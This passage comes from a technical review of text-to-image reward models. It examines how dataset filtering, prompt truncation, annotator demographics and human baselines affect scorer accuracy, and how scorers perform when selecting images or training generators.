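Suppose each checker agrees with 65% of the human labels and their errors are unrelated (invented numbers). Both are wrong on 0.35 × 0.35 = 12% of pairs. With those pairs gone, each checker's accuracy is

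0.65 / 0.88 = 74%

An equally good scorer whose errors are unrelated to theirs stays at 65%. A scorer that shares some of their mistakes lands in between.

The test pairs come from the cleaned data, and the filter seems to have affected the results. The version of HPSv3 rebuilt on Qwen3-VL is as accurate as the original on HPDv3, but on HPDv3++ it trails by 7.3 points on aesthetics and 5.9 on text-following. Only the original served as a checker when the data was filtered. HPSv3++ resembles both checkers because it descends from HPSv3 and runs on a smaller Qwen3-VL, and HPDv3++ is also its own test set. Its 88.1% on text-following therefore doesn't measure how well it would predict another group's labels.

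Cleaning reduced the text-following pairs from about 145,000 to 95,000 and the aesthetic pairs from 164,000 to 117,000, though these totals also include duplicates and pairs with faulty prompts.

### Details that the prompt did not mention

Newer generators fill an image with things nobody asked for, such as background, texture and lighting. In July 2025, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, argued that scorers built on CLIP and BLIP wrongly mark such images down. They describe CLIP's score roughly as

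shared information / √(information in the text × information in the image)

If a text holds 4 units of information and the image shows exactly those, the score is 4 / √(4 × 4) = 1. If the image holds 16 units, including the same 4, the score drops to 4 / √(4 × 16) = 0.5. This is only an analogy for how CLIP behaves, since CLIP measures the angle between two vectors, not amounts of information.

To test the idea, they took 800 prompts, had a language model expand each with fitting style and detail, and made images from both versions with six generators. ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 all gave lower average scores to the images from expanded prompts, for every generator. These are the changes for two of them:

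| Generator | ImageReward | PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | −0.27 | −0.29 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | −0.03 | −0.06 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 (two versions) | −0.04 and −0.08 | −0.02 and −0.10 |
| FLUX.1 schnell | −0.08 | −0.08 |
| FLUX.1 dev | −0.02 | −0.12 |

The direction is consistent, but the effect is small. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a PickScore gap of 0.12 gives the plainer image a 53% chance of being preferred. The score drops most for Stable Diffusion 1.5, the weakest generator, which may well have left out part of the original request when the prompt got longer. If so, the lower score was correct. People also did not compare the two sets of images. The evidence that the detailed ones are better is their higher score from the aesthetic predictor.

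### The proposed remedy

Ba and colleagues' remedy has two parts. The first is a score for how fully the image contains what the text describes, with a ceiling. For ordinary images the training target is

min(CLIP score / threshold, 1)

The final score is the product of two parts. The first depends on the image's CLIP score and is capped at 1 once that score passes a threshold. With a threshold of 0.30 (an invented value), a CLIP score of 0.24 gives 0.8, while 0.33 and 0.36 both give 1. Extra detail therefore doesn't lower this part as long as the CLIP score stays above the threshold. The second part rates visual quality and ignores the prompt.

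They trained both parts on 360,000 triplets. Each has a rejected and a preferred image from Pick-a-Pic, plus a new image that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large made from an expanded prompt. They always ranked the new image best, without a human vote.

| Scorer | Preferred over rejected | Detailed over preferred | Detailed over rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 64.3 | 52.8 | 63.8 |
| ImageReward | 64.6 | 58.0 | 68.8 |
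| HPSv2 | 67.0 | 71.6 | 80.0 |
| PickScore | **74.8** | 75.4 | 86.9 |
| New scorer | 66.4 | **100** | **100** |

Only the first column uses human choices, and there the new scorer is about level with HPSv2 and two points above plain CLIP. PickScore leads that column, but it was trained on data from the same source. The perfect scores in the other two columns are suspect because every "best" image comes from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, so a scorer could get them all right by recognising that generator's images. PickScore already picks the detailed image three times out of four, so any penalty it applies to extra detail is usually smaller than the credit it gives for a better picture.

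Some human evidence supports the remedy. Ten annotators compared images from generators trained on the new scores with images from the generator before this training, across 300 prompts. The generator trained on the quality score alone won 70.9% of comparisons, and the one trained on the capped text score alone won 56.2%. The capped text score, which is the part of the remedy that stops penalising extra detail, had the smaller effect.

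Later results point to the opposite fault. In October 2026, Ban and colleagues found that a generator trained only on a preference score drifts towards generic embellishment and sometimes fails to follow the prompt. *DiT-Reward* (2026) similarly reports that invented details accumulated during training against either of two scorers. Even Ba and colleagues note that training on PickScore increased detail but distorted style and colour. A slight penalty in the average score evidently doesn't stop a generator from learning embellishments that score well.

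Whether extra detail is a fault depends on the request, so a scorer that always rewards or always punishes unmentioned detail will be wrong for some users. Ban and colleagues give the example of a country road in an Impressionist style, where adding a woman or some flowers is a fair creative choice. A request for a minimalist image does not allow such additions. They had a language model sort prompts by how literally the user wanted them followed, and penalised additions only for the strict ones. Compared with penalising additions everywhere, this raised the trained generator's win rate over the original, with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, from 60.5% to 64.2% with their own scorer and from 52.0% to 58.1% with PickScore. On 400 prompts, the language model's sorting matched human labels 89.5% of the time.

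### Prompts that are too long to read

A scorer can also go wrong because it never receives the whole prompt. CLIP's text encoder reads at most 77 tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Two are reserved for marking the start and end, leaving room for about 60 English words. PickScore, HPSv2 and MPS inherit this limit, and their code cuts off anything beyond it. ImageReward's code cuts prompts off after 35 tokens, or about 25 words. HPSv3 and UnifiedReward use language models that can read thousands of tokens, so ordinary prompts fit.

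Recent test sets contain prompts long enough for these limits to matter. Half of the English prompts in HPDv3++ have 32 words or more, and the average is 61. A CLIP scorer would process roughly the first eighth of a prompt as long as those in *Arena-T2I Hard*.

Cutting the prompt doesn't favour either image, since both lose the same words, but the scorer can't check either image against the missing part. Tang, Feng and colleagues (2026) built training data for their own scorer in *Enhancing Spatial Understanding in Image Generation via Reward Modeling*. One prompt in that data describes a rooftop garden with a planter, a trellis, a watering can, a cushion and two lanterns, and ends by saying that the left lantern is bronze and the right one blue. It is paired with an image made from the same prompt with the two colours swapped. By a rough count, the colours come just after the 75 tokens of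 text that CLIP can take, so PickScore would have to choose between the two images without the only words that distinguish them.

### A benchmark about positions

Tang and colleagues also published a test set of 365 image pairs in February 2026. GPT-5 wrote prompts that describe where several objects are relative to one another, then changed one to three of these spatial relations in each prompt. For each pair, either Qwen-Image, HunyuanImage 2.1 or Seedream 4.0 made one image from the original prompt and one from the changed prompt. People checked that the first image matched the original prompt and the second did not. Because the same generator made both images, differences in style and quality between them should mostly be random.

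| Model | Type | One relation changed | Two or three changed | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | Scorer | 43.3 | 49.1 | 46.3 |
| ImageReward | Scorer | 43.9 | 51.3 | 47.9 |
| PickScore | Scorer | 46.1 | 55.1 | 50.9 |
| HPSv3 | Scorer | 60.6 | 69.7 | 65.2 |
| VQAScore | Question-answering model | 56.7 | 63.8 | 60.3 |
| UnifiedReward | Between scorer and judge | 58.3 | 62.7 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Judge | 57.2 | 63.2 | 60.2 |
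| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Judge | 71.1 | 81.6 | 76.4 |
| GPT-5 | Judge | 85.5 | 92.4 | 89.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judge | 93.3 | 96.8 | 95.1 |
| SpatialScore | Scorer for positions | 93.9 | 97.8 | 95.8 |

An accuracy near 50% on 365 pairs has a margin of error of about five points, so the three older scorers are not measurably better than chance. HPSv3 is clearly above chance but 30 points behind Gemini 2.5 Pro.

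SpatialScore is the researchers' own scorer, and the prompts and images in this test set were made in the same way as its 80,000 training pairs. The paper says that SpatialScore surpasses the leading proprietary models, but its lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro is two or three pairs. The result does show that a 7-billion-parameter model can learn the task. SpatialScore starts from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which gets only 60.2% when used as a judge.

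The benchmark combines new generators, long prompts and a hard kind of question, so we can't tell from it which of these causes the older scorers to do poorly. Truncation of long prompts can't be the only reason, because HPSv3 and the Qwen judges receive the full text and still make many mistakes.

### Keeping the image and changing the prompt

*Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (November 2026) takes the generator out of the comparison. Su, Wang and colleagues converted existing tests of visual understanding so that each scorer saw one image with two captions, one right and one wrong. They then counted how often the right caption got the higher score. Because both captions go with the same image, its looks can't affect the result.

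| What the wrong caption changes | ImageReward | PickScore | HPSv2 | HPSv3 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds an object or attribute | 96.1 | 81.6 | 91.9 | 79.9 | 98.3 |
| Swaps attributes or objects | 83.9 | 64.9 | 67.0 | 72.1 | 95.7 |
| Position (WhatsUp) | 52.0 | 50.6 | 50.0 | 85.9 | 97.0 |
| Number of objects (CV-Bench) | 55.6 | 52.8 | 56.2 | 62.7 | 70.5 |
| Average of all eight tests | 68.5 | 63.8 | 66.3 | 76.5 | 89.4 |

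The position row helps explain Tang and colleagues' results. WhatsUp has simple photographs and short captions, such as one object above another. ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 still score at chance on it, so they fail at spatial relations even without a new generator or a long prompt.

A weakness of this design is that a scorer's numbers may not be comparable across prompts, which can decide the result when two prompts share an image. For instance, ImageReward's 96.1% on added objects could partly reflect a tendency to score longer captions lower. This is less of a concern for positions, because Tang and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and varied the image, and the same three scorers were also at chance in that test.

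Su and colleagues also conclude that preference training damages visual skills. When they fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on ImageReward's data, its visual understanding fell, and training fewer layers or averaging the trained weights with the original ones did not prevent this. Their other evidence is that HPSv3 is 12.9 points behind Qwen2.5-VL-7B on average. That comparison is weaker because HPSv3 started from the earlier Qwen2-VL, and some of the gap may be the difference between two generations of Qwen.

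Adding a different kind of training pair worked better. Su and colleagues added about 37,000 pairs, each with one image and two captions, to ImageReward's 120,000 ordinary pairs. The resulting scorer gets 66.3% on ImageReward's test set, half a point below HPSv3, and does much better than any preference-trained scorer on the caption tests. Many of the added pairs cover the same skills as those tests, including position and counting, so some of that improvement is expected. The result on ImageReward's set shows that a scorer can learn to check positions and numbers without getting worse at predicting which image people prefer.

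## Changing who annotates and which labels are kept

A scorer's accuracy depends on whose choices count as correct and which of those choices are kept in the test set, even when the images and prompts stay the same.

### The people behind the labels

| Source | Who chose | How they qualified | Choices per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic | 4,375 volunteers (training set), judging images for their own prompts | Gmail or Discord login | One |
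| ImageReward | Hired annotators, 95.8% with college-level education or more | A test of agreement with the researchers and other annotators | One, checked by an inspector |
| HPDv2 | 50 paid annotators and 7 checkers | A trial ranking of 300 groups of images | One in training, ten in the test set |
| HPDv3 | Paid annotators, including students, teachers and engineers | At least 16 of 20 pairs right, as judged by professional artists | 9 to 19 |
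| Midjourney | Users picking from four images for their own prompts | None | One |
| Arenas | Visitors to the site | None | Usually one |

Only the Pick-a-Pic and Midjourney users, and the arena visitors who write their own prompts, know what they wanted to see. Ma and colleagues used the Midjourney choices only for training, so it is unknown how well HPSv3 predicts those users' choices.

Screening removes careless annotators, but it can also remove careful ones with unusual taste. For HPDv3, 20 professional artists labelled 600 pairs, and each applicant had to match them on at least 16 of 20 pairs drawn from that set. Someone who guessed would have a 0.6% chance of passing. Someone who agrees with the artists on 70% of pairs in the long run would have a 24% chance, and someone who agrees on 80% would have a 63% chance. HPDv2's screening allowed more disagreement. Wu and colleagues hired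 61% of applicants, and those who often disagreed with the checkers could still be hired if they could explain their choices.

The paid annotators are also young. Of HPDv2's 57 annotators, 50 were between 18 and 35, and 89% of HPDv3's were between 18 and 40. Most of the paid annotators were probably in China, too. ImageReward's annotators were given Chinese translations of the prompts, HPDv2's were paid in yuan, and HPDv3's came from the Chinese crowdsourcing platform Fuxi Youling. Pick-a-Pic recruited its annotators through Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit. When PickScore does worse on the other test sets, differences between the annotators' countries could be part of the reason, but no published comparison isolates their effect.

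### People as a yardstick

Wu and colleagues report two human baselines for HPDv2. Two annotators agree with each other on 78.1% of pairs, and one annotator agrees with the annotators' average ranking on 85.0%.

The second figure is higher because one person's unusual taste rarely changes the average ranking. For the same reason, a scorer that has learned the majority's preferences can predict one person's choice better than another person does, but the majority's choice is still the best available prediction.

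Scorers and people therefore have to be compared on the same kind of label. HPSv2's 83.3% on HPDv2 seems to measure agreement with the averaged ranking, so the matching human figure is 85.0%, not 78.1%. The paper lists HPSv2's accuracy for each pair of generators. These accuracies have a weighted average of 83.3%, and all of them are consistent with one label for each of 400 prompts, not ten. On this comparison, HPSv2 is slightly worse than a single annotator at predicting the group's preference.

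The human agreement figures for ImageReward's test set are less reliable. Wu and colleagues report 65.3% agreement between two people and 53.9% between one person and the average. Both numbers match figures that Xu and colleagues measured on 778 pairs from 40 prompts outside the test set. Xu and colleagues also drew the test set from annotators who agreed more with the researchers, so two people may agree on more than 65.3% of its pairs.

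The 53.9% can't be an ordinary rate of agreement with the majority. Suppose a share a of people prefer the more popular image in a pair, and let d = 2a − 1. Then

P(two people agree) = (1 + d²) / 2

P(one person matches the majority) = (1 + d) / 2

For each pair of images, d is the share of people who prefer the more popular image minus the share who prefer the other. Two people agree with probability (1 + d²)/2, and one person matches the majority with probability (1 + d)/2. Because d is between 0 and 1, its average is at least the average of d² and at most the square root of that average. So if two people agree 65.3% of the time, one person must match the majority between 65.3% and 77.7% of the time. A reported figure outside this range may come from counting evenly split votes as disagreements. For HPDv2, the range is 78.1% to 87.5%, which includes the reported 85.0%.

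The next table compares each scorer with one person on the same kind of label. The first row is the person's accuracy in percent, and the other rows show how many points each scorer is above or below it. On Pick-a-Pic, the human accuracy comes from friends and colleagues of Kirstain et al., who tried to guess the users' choices.

| | ImageReward | Pick-a-Pic | HPDv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 65.3 | 68.0 | 85.0 |
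| HPSv3 | +1.5 | +4.8 | +0.4 |
| MPS | +2.2 | −4.9 | −1.5 |
| HPSv2 | +0.4 | −4.2 | −1.7 |
| PickScore | −3.7 | +2.5 | −5.2 |
| HPS | −4.1 | −1.3 | −7.4 |
| ImageReward | −0.2 | −6.9 | −11.0 |

Only HPSv3 matches or beats a person on all three datasets, and its training data included pairs from each. If its accuracy on Pick-a-Pic excludes ties, its lead there shrinks to 1.7 points.

Kirstain and colleagues call PickScore's result superhuman, but they explain that it beats only people who don't know what the user had in mind. Its lead is 12 or 13 of 500 pairs, which could be chance. They also take the result as a reason to collect labels from real users instead of expert annotators. That doesn't quite follow, because a single outsider would do worse than a good scorer even if users and outsiders had the same taste on average. A better test would check how well PickScore predicts the outsiders'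 own choices on the same 500 pairs. If it predicted those as well as it predicts the users' choices, it would have learned general taste rather than something specific to users judging their own prompts.

Comparing a scorer's accuracy with human agreement can also reveal failures that don't show in its average. HPDv2's annotators agreed about equally often whether they were comparing Stable Diffusion 1.4 with VQ-Diffusion (82.4%) or with VQGAN+CLIP (81.9%). HPSv2 got 90.3% of the VQ-Diffusion comparisons right but only 70.5% of the VQGAN+CLIP ones. VQGAN+CLIP adjusts an image until CLIP rates it a good match for the prompt. HPSv2 is a fine-tuned CLIP, so it may still overrate images made this way.

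### What happens when disputed pairs are dropped

Take 1,000 invented pairs. On 500 clear pairs, 95% of people prefer the same image, and on 500 disputed pairs only 55% do. Scorer A is right on 85% of the clear pairs and 55% of the disputed ones:

(0.85 × 500 + 0.55 × 500) / 1,000 = 70%

Now a filter drops 400 of the disputed pairs because too few annotators agreed on them:

(0.85 × 500 + 0.55 × 100) / 600 = 80%

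Scorer A gains ten points without changing at all. Scorer B, which is right on 75% of the clear pairs and 55% of the disputed ones, gains less:

| | All 1,000 pairs | The 600 kept pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer A | 70.0% | 80.0% |
| Scorer B | 65.0% | 71.7% |
| One person | 75.0% | 88.3% |

The filter also widens the gap between the two scorers, and between scorer A and a person, from 5 points to 8.3. A scorer's lead on filtered pairs therefore overstates its lead on unfiltered pairs.

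HPDv2's published figures show the same effect with a real scorer. In 24 of the 45 pairings of image sources, two annotators agreed at least 80% of the time. Keeping only those 24 leaves 8,100 of the 15,300 image pairs and raises HPSv2's accuracy from 83.3% to 89.9%. Its accuracy on the excluded pairs is about 76%. Filtering individual image pairs could have a larger effect, because even the source pairings with the most agreement include some disputed image pairs.

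HPDv3 is the more heavily filtered dataset. Ma and colleagues describe a 90% agreement threshold and keep newly annotated pairs for training only if confidence in the label is at least 0.95. They report average agreement of 76.5% for HPDv3 and 59.9% for HPDv2.

Those percentages may be corrected for chance, so that 0% means agreement no better than coin flips. They can't be the uncorrected rates at which two people agree, because Wu and colleagues found a rate of 78.1% for HPDv2's test set. Correcting that rate for chance gives 2 × 78.1 − 100 = 56.2%, which is close to the 59.9% for HPDv2. HPDv3's 76.5% would then mean that two annotators agree on about 88% of pairs, compared with 80% for HPDv2.

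If so, the clearer labels alone should make HPDv3 easier. Keeping the 24 clearest pairings in HPDv2 raised agreement between annotators from 78% to 86% and HPSv2's accuracy by 6.7 points. Agreement is higher in HPDv3 than in HPDv2 by about as much, yet HPSv2's accuracy is 18 points lower on HPDv3. Without the clearer labels, the drop might have been about 25 points. This is a rough estimate, because the two datasets also differ in images, prompts and annotators.

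The confidence threshold is also hard to interpret. In one of Ma and colleagues' examples, eight of nine votes (88.9%) agreed and the confidence is 0.98. In another, 94.7% of votes (18 of 19) agreed, but the confidence is only 0.95. The score must therefore depend on something besides the share of votes, perhaps each annotator's record.

Multimodal RewardBench 2 uses professional annotators and drops pairs on which people disagreed. HPDv3++ uses an existing scorer and a judge to reject some human labels.

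### The same images judged by different people

Testing whether a scorer follows one group more closely than another requires several groups to label the same images. For one of the main scorers, the closest test is by Xu and colleagues, in which researchers and hired annotators judged the same 778 pairs. The table shows the percentage agreement.

| | With researchers | With single annotators | With the annotators' majority |
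|---|---|---|---|
| A researcher | 71.2 | 65.3 | 73.4 |
| ImageReward | 64.5 | 65.3 | 70.5 |
| CLIP | 57.8 | 54.3 | 54.4 |

ImageReward predicts the researchers' and the annotators' judgments about equally well. The two groups were not independent, though, since the hiring test favoured annotators who agreed with the researchers. On the same images, ImageReward does five points better at predicting the annotators' majority judgment than the judgments of single annotators.

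Instructions can also change the labels. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) asked 47 people to rank faces, four at a time. They asked some participants to rank by image quality and others by aesthetic preference. They told participants that all the faces were AI-generated, but half were real photographs. Among the real photographs, both groups tended to rank faces higher when they found them more attractive, and the tendency was stronger in the aesthetic group (p = 0.028).

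The scorers show a similar pattern. Mannering and colleagues edited 100 face pictures to strengthen or weaken one of 40 attributes at a time. Making a face more "attractive" correlated with a higher score from all five scorers, at 0.68 for HPSv2.1, 0.64 for PickScore, 0.52 for HPSv3 and 0.49 for MPS, but only 0.30 for ImageReward. The instructions for ImageReward's annotators covered fidelity, harmlessness and match to the prompt, but included little about personal taste. That may be why attractiveness affects its score less, but the five scorers also differ in training images and design.

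Generators can rank differently depending on which question voters answer. *Finding the Subjective Truth* (Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen, 2024) collected about 700,000 votes on each of three questions about the same images from four generators. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium came last when people chose the image they preferred, but second when they chose the more plausible one. DALL·E 3 came second on preference and last on plausibility.

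The voters came from 145 countries, and every pair got 26 votes on each question. Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen, who work for the annotation company Rapidata, argue that such a varied pool greatly reduces the risk of bias. But they don't break the votes down by country, age or gender, so the paper doesn't show whether these groups prefer different images. They also didn't test any scorers.

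Two other studies do compare groups, though not on which of two images people prefer. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) had 637 people rate 1,000 generated images for harm. The raters came in nearly equal numbers from 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity. A woman gave a higher harm score than a man with probability 0.55, and a Black rater gave a higher one than a White rater with probability 0.57. The probability was 0.503 between the youngest and oldest groups, almost an even chance. The differences between groups were small compared with the overall disagreement, which was large partly because the researchers had chosen images that earlier raters disagreed about.

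Rastogi and colleagues also tested a small judge, a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model. When they told it which group to represent, its ratings correlated only weakly with those of every gender, age and ethnic group (0.22 to 0.25).

Nationality made a much larger difference in the other study. Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Jury Duty*, asked five annotators from the United States and five from mainland China to rate 626 generated images of food, clothing and buildings on a scale from 1 to 5. Each group was fairly consistent internally, but the correlation between the two groups' ratings was −0.12. Six judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were closer to the Chinese group:

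| Average error of the judges | Against the US group | Against the Chinese group |
|---|---|---|
| Images with American themes | 0.87 | 1.10 |
| Images with Chinese themes | 1.83 | 0.94 |
| All images | 1.37 | 1.03 |

The judges rarely gave a 1 or a 2, which by itself brings their scores closer to those of whichever group is more generous. Lee and colleagues found that this explains only part of the gap. They had also selected many of the images to divide the groups, and the questions were about what the images showed, such as whether a meal from a convenience store is appealing. The negative correlation therefore doesn't mean that Americans and Chinese people disagree about which of two generated images is better.

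*CulturalFrames* (2025) collected ratings in ten countries, but the prompts also differed by country, so differences in ratings between countries could come from the raters or the images. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) found that HPS and ImageReward generally give the highest scores to images of White people, but this result is about the people pictured rather than the raters.

None of these studies, and no other study found so far, measures whether PickScore, HPSv2, MPS or HPSv3 predicts one country, age group or gender better than another. HPDv2 can't be used for this comparison because its records don't link choices to individual annotators. Researchers could use Rapidata's votes if the company matched each vote to the voter's location, age and gender. They would score Rapidata's 27,072 image pairs once and compute accuracy for each group. They would also need to report how often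 people within each group agree, since a scorer will look more accurate for a group whose members agree more.

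## What happens when a scorer selects or trains

Accuracy on fixed pairs is only a stand-in for usefulness. Most people who use a scorer want it to pick good images or improve a generator, and it could do well on a test set and still fail at both. Tong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into RL for Image Generation with CoT*, tried both uses with the same scorers but let automatic metrics decide how well they worked. Of the five trials in this table, three relied on people or judges instead:

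| Trial | What the scorers or judges did | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Picked one of 64 images; trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 | People |
| Ma and colleagues | Picked a generator, then refined its images | People |
| Hu and colleagues | Picked one of eight images | Automatic metrics |
| Tong and colleagues | Picked one of four images; trained Janus-Pro | Automatic metrics |
| Ban and colleagues | Trained FLUX.2 and Ideogram 4 | Two judges, then arena voters |

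### Picking one image of 64

Xu and colleagues used HPS, PickScore and ImageReward separately to pick the best of 64 images for a prompt. They also used each scorer to train Stable Diffusion 1.4. Annotators then ranked the results along with the generator's ordinary images. The last two columns show how often annotators preferred a scorer's result to an ordinary image.

| Scorer | Accuracy, ImageReward's test set | Accuracy, Pick-a-Pic | Wins after selection | Wins after training |
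|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 60.8% | 66.7% | 67.2% | 52.9% |
| PickScore | 62.8% | 70.5% | 72.2% | 56.9% |
| ImageReward | 65.1% | 61.1% | 73.3% | 58.4% |

A second set of deliberately difficult prompts gave the same order, with 69.2%, 72.7% and 74.4% for selection and 52.9%, 55.1% and 58.7% for training.

The scorers rank in the same order by accuracy on ImageReward's test set, but not on Pick-a-Pic, where ImageReward comes last. The trial's conditions were close to those ImageReward was trained on. It used DiffusionDB prompts and a Stable Diffusion generator, and the annotators probably followed the criteria behind ImageReward's training labels. In this trial, accuracy predicted usefulness when the test pairs resembled the images the scorer had to choose from.

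Judging by the win counts, each rate in the table appears to be based on about 180 comparisons, which gives a margin of error of about seven points. That is too few comparisons to show a difference between PickScore and ImageReward, or to show that training with HPS helped.

In another test, annotators marked the best of eight images for each of 371 prompts. Each of the three scorers gave that image its highest score about 38% to 40% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The scorers did about equally well on this task, even though they differed in pairwise accuracy.

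The trial also shows why a scorer's own average is a poor measure of how much it helped. On ImageReward's scale, images picked by ImageReward averaged 1.23 above the baseline and those picked by PickScore averaged 0.60 above it, but people liked the two sets about equally. Picking the highest of 64 scores favours images that the scorer overrates as well as images that are good, so the winning score is too high on average.

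### Why modest accuracy is enough for selection

A scorer with 65% accuracy can win 73% of comparisons because the best of 64 images has a far higher score than a typical image, whereas the two images in a test pair often have similar scores.

Suppose that, across all the images a generator could make for a prompt, scores and people's opinions both follow bell curves with correlation ρ. Then

pairwise accuracy = ½ + arcsin(ρ) / π

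An accuracy of 65.1% corresponds to a correlation of ρ = 0.46. The highest of 64 scores averages 2.34 standard deviations above the mean, so people should rate the chosen image 0.46 × 2.34 = 1.07 standard deviations above average. It would beat a random image about 79% of the time. The same calculation gives 75% for PickScore and 71% for HPS.

People's actual choices were about three to five points lower for each scorer, which is within the margin of error. The shortfall could also be real, because the correlation may be weaker among the few images with extreme scores.

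Even a weak scorer is useful by this calculation. PickScore's 58.6% accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench 2 corresponds to ρ = 0.27. If that correlation held for pairs from a single generator, PickScore's pick would beat a random image about 61% of the time with eight candidates and 67% with 64.

### Two later selection trials

For HPSv3, Ma and colleagues tested a longer procedure called Chain-of-Human-Preference. The scorer first scores images made for the prompt by FLUX.1 dev, Kolors, Playground v2.5 and Stable Diffusion 3, and picks the generator with the highest average. That generator makes a batch of images, and the scorer picks the best one. The procedure adds noise to this image, and the generator starts the next batch from it. After four rounds, the procedure returns the highest-scoring image from any round.

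People compared the results on 100 images and preferred HPSv3's to ImageReward's 87% of the time. With 100 comparisons, the margin of error is about seven points, so HPSv3's advantage is real for this procedure. Ma and colleagues also report a clear lead over PickScore and HPSv2, but they don't describe the people who judged the images.

The study doesn't isolate how well a scorer picks the better of two similar images. HPSv3 was trained on images from three of the four candidate generators, and it gives Stable Diffusion 3 much lower scores than the other three. If ImageReward picked Stable Diffusion 3 more often, HPSv3 could have won many comparisons through its choice of generator in the first step. A trial with one fixed generator would separate the ability to choose between similar images from the ability to choose a generator.

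Hu and colleagues held the generator constant. For each of the four tasks in Multimodal RewardBench 2, they took one strong and one weaker model and generated eight answers per question. Each of seven judges then picked the best answer through a knockout tournament. With GPT-5 as the judge, FLUX's score on GenAI-Bench (ratings) rose from 73% to 79%.

For every task and both models, the judges' accuracy on the suite correlated above 0.8 with the quality of the images they picked. With only seven judges, though, a correlation of 0.8 has a 95% interval from about 0.1 to 0.97. The eight correlations are also weaker evidence than eight independent ones would be, because they all come from the same judges. No people rated the selected images, and none of the seven judges was a scorer such as PickScore or HPSv3. The trial therefore supports using the suite to choose a judge, but it provides no direct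 evidence about scorers.

### From selection to training

In Xu and colleagues' trial, training a generator produced much smaller gains than selection did. The generator, Stable Diffusion, turns noise into an image in steps. Their training method, ReFL, stops at a random point in the last ten of 40 steps, predicts the finished image from there and scores it. It then changes the generator's weights to raise the score. Ordinary training on captioned images continues at the same time, which keeps the generator from fitting the scorer too closely.

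The training method mattered more than the scorer. In a larger comparison, also judged by people, Xu and colleagues used ImageReward with several training methods. ReFL won 58.8% of comparisons with the untrained generator. RAFT, which repeatedly trains the generator on its own highest-scoring images, won 49.9% after one round, 30.9% after two and 21.0% after three. Xu and colleagues attribute the fall to overfitting. Repeated training on generated images could also have caused part of it, even if the scorer was not at fault.

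Tong and colleagues compared selection with two training methods, DPO and GRPO, on Janus-Pro, a generator that builds an image piece by piece, as a language model builds a sentence. Both methods generate four images for each training prompt. DPO trains the generator to favour the highest-scoring image over the lowest-scoring one, while GRPO trains it to favour images that score above the average of the four. The training prompts came from the benchmark T2I-CompBench. The second benchmark, GenEval, has short prompts and uses an object detector to check objects, colours, counts and positions.

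| Use, benchmark | HPS family | ImageReward | UnifiedReward | No scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of four, GenEval | 82.1 | 82.4 | 84.5 | 78.0 |
| GRPO, GenEval | 79.2 | 79.3 | 81.0 | 78.0 |
| DPO, GenEval | 77.3 | 77.7 | 80.0 | 78.0 |
| GRPO, T2I-CompBench | 50.5 | 49.8 | 48.0 | 38.6 |
| DPO, T2I-CompBench | 53.9 | 55.7 | 53.9 | 38.6 |

Tong and colleagues note that the scorers rank in the same order in all three GenEval rows, and infer that a scorer that generalises better may also produce a generator that generalises better. UnifiedReward leads each time, but the other two are never more than 0.4 points apart. On T2I-CompBench, GRPO reverses the order. How well a scorer selected images therefore predicted how well it trained a generator on GenEval but not on T2I-CompBench, and neither benchmark measures which images people prefer.

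Selection also beat training on GenEval with every scorer, and DPO with two of the scorers left the generator slightly worse than before.

### Why training finds a scorer's mistakes

A selected image still comes from the original generator. Training changes what the generator makes, so it can produce images that neither the scorer's training data nor any test set contains.

If one image in 1,000 had a lighting effect that a scorer greatly overrates, a test set of 1,000 pairs would contain about two such images, and overrating them would lower accuracy by at most about 0.2 points. In best-of-64 selection, about 6% of prompts would have at least one candidate with the effect.

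Training amplifies the same fault. In Ban and colleagues' set-up, each round uses 1,152 images, so on average about one would have the light effect. Because that image scores high, training makes the effect slightly more common in the next round, which provides more high-scoring examples to learn from. After enough rounds, the effect could be in nearly every image. Scores would rise steadily, while the scorer's accuracy on the old test set would stay the same.

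Something like this seems to have happened when Ma and colleagues trained a version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 with each of four scorers. Their example images from the HPSv2 version contain pointless accessories, spots of light and objects that the prompt did not mention. Those from the HPSv3 version contain fewer. Ma and colleagues chose the examples and report no human vote on them, so the images are better evidence of what faults can occur than of how often they do.

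Scorers may also be less accurate on such images even before training starts. One sign of this is that HPSv2 has trouble with images from VQGAN+CLIP, which makes a picture by optimising it against CLIP. HPSv3++ takes the generator's training progress as an input to address the problem.

### A scorer trained on arena votes

In October 2026, Ban and colleagues, most of whom work at the company behind Arena, reported the largest of these training trials. Their scorer adds a single linear layer to Qwen3.6-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters. They trained it with the Bradley–Terry loss on about 5 million votes, cast between April 2025 and June 2026, on images from more than 100 generators. Before training, they removed careless voters and poor prompts. They also slightly changed the colours of the training images and added faint noise so that the scorer would depend less on such details.

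The paper doesn't report this scorer's accuracy on held-out votes. Readers can only infer the scorer's quality from the generators trained with it, so they can't check whether higher accuracy led to a better generator.

Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2, a generator with 32 billion parameters, on 10,000 filtered arena prompts. For each prompt it made 24 images, and the training method moved the generator towards the ones with higher rewards. Every 30 rounds, Gemini 3.5 Flash compared the new version with the original on 1,000 other prompts, and the paper reports the best of the five versions tested. GPT-5.4 then judged the same versions. Each cell gives the share of comparisons that the trained generator won:

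| Reward used in training | Arena scorer, Gemini | PickScore, Gemini | Arena scorer, GPT-5.4 | PickScore, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
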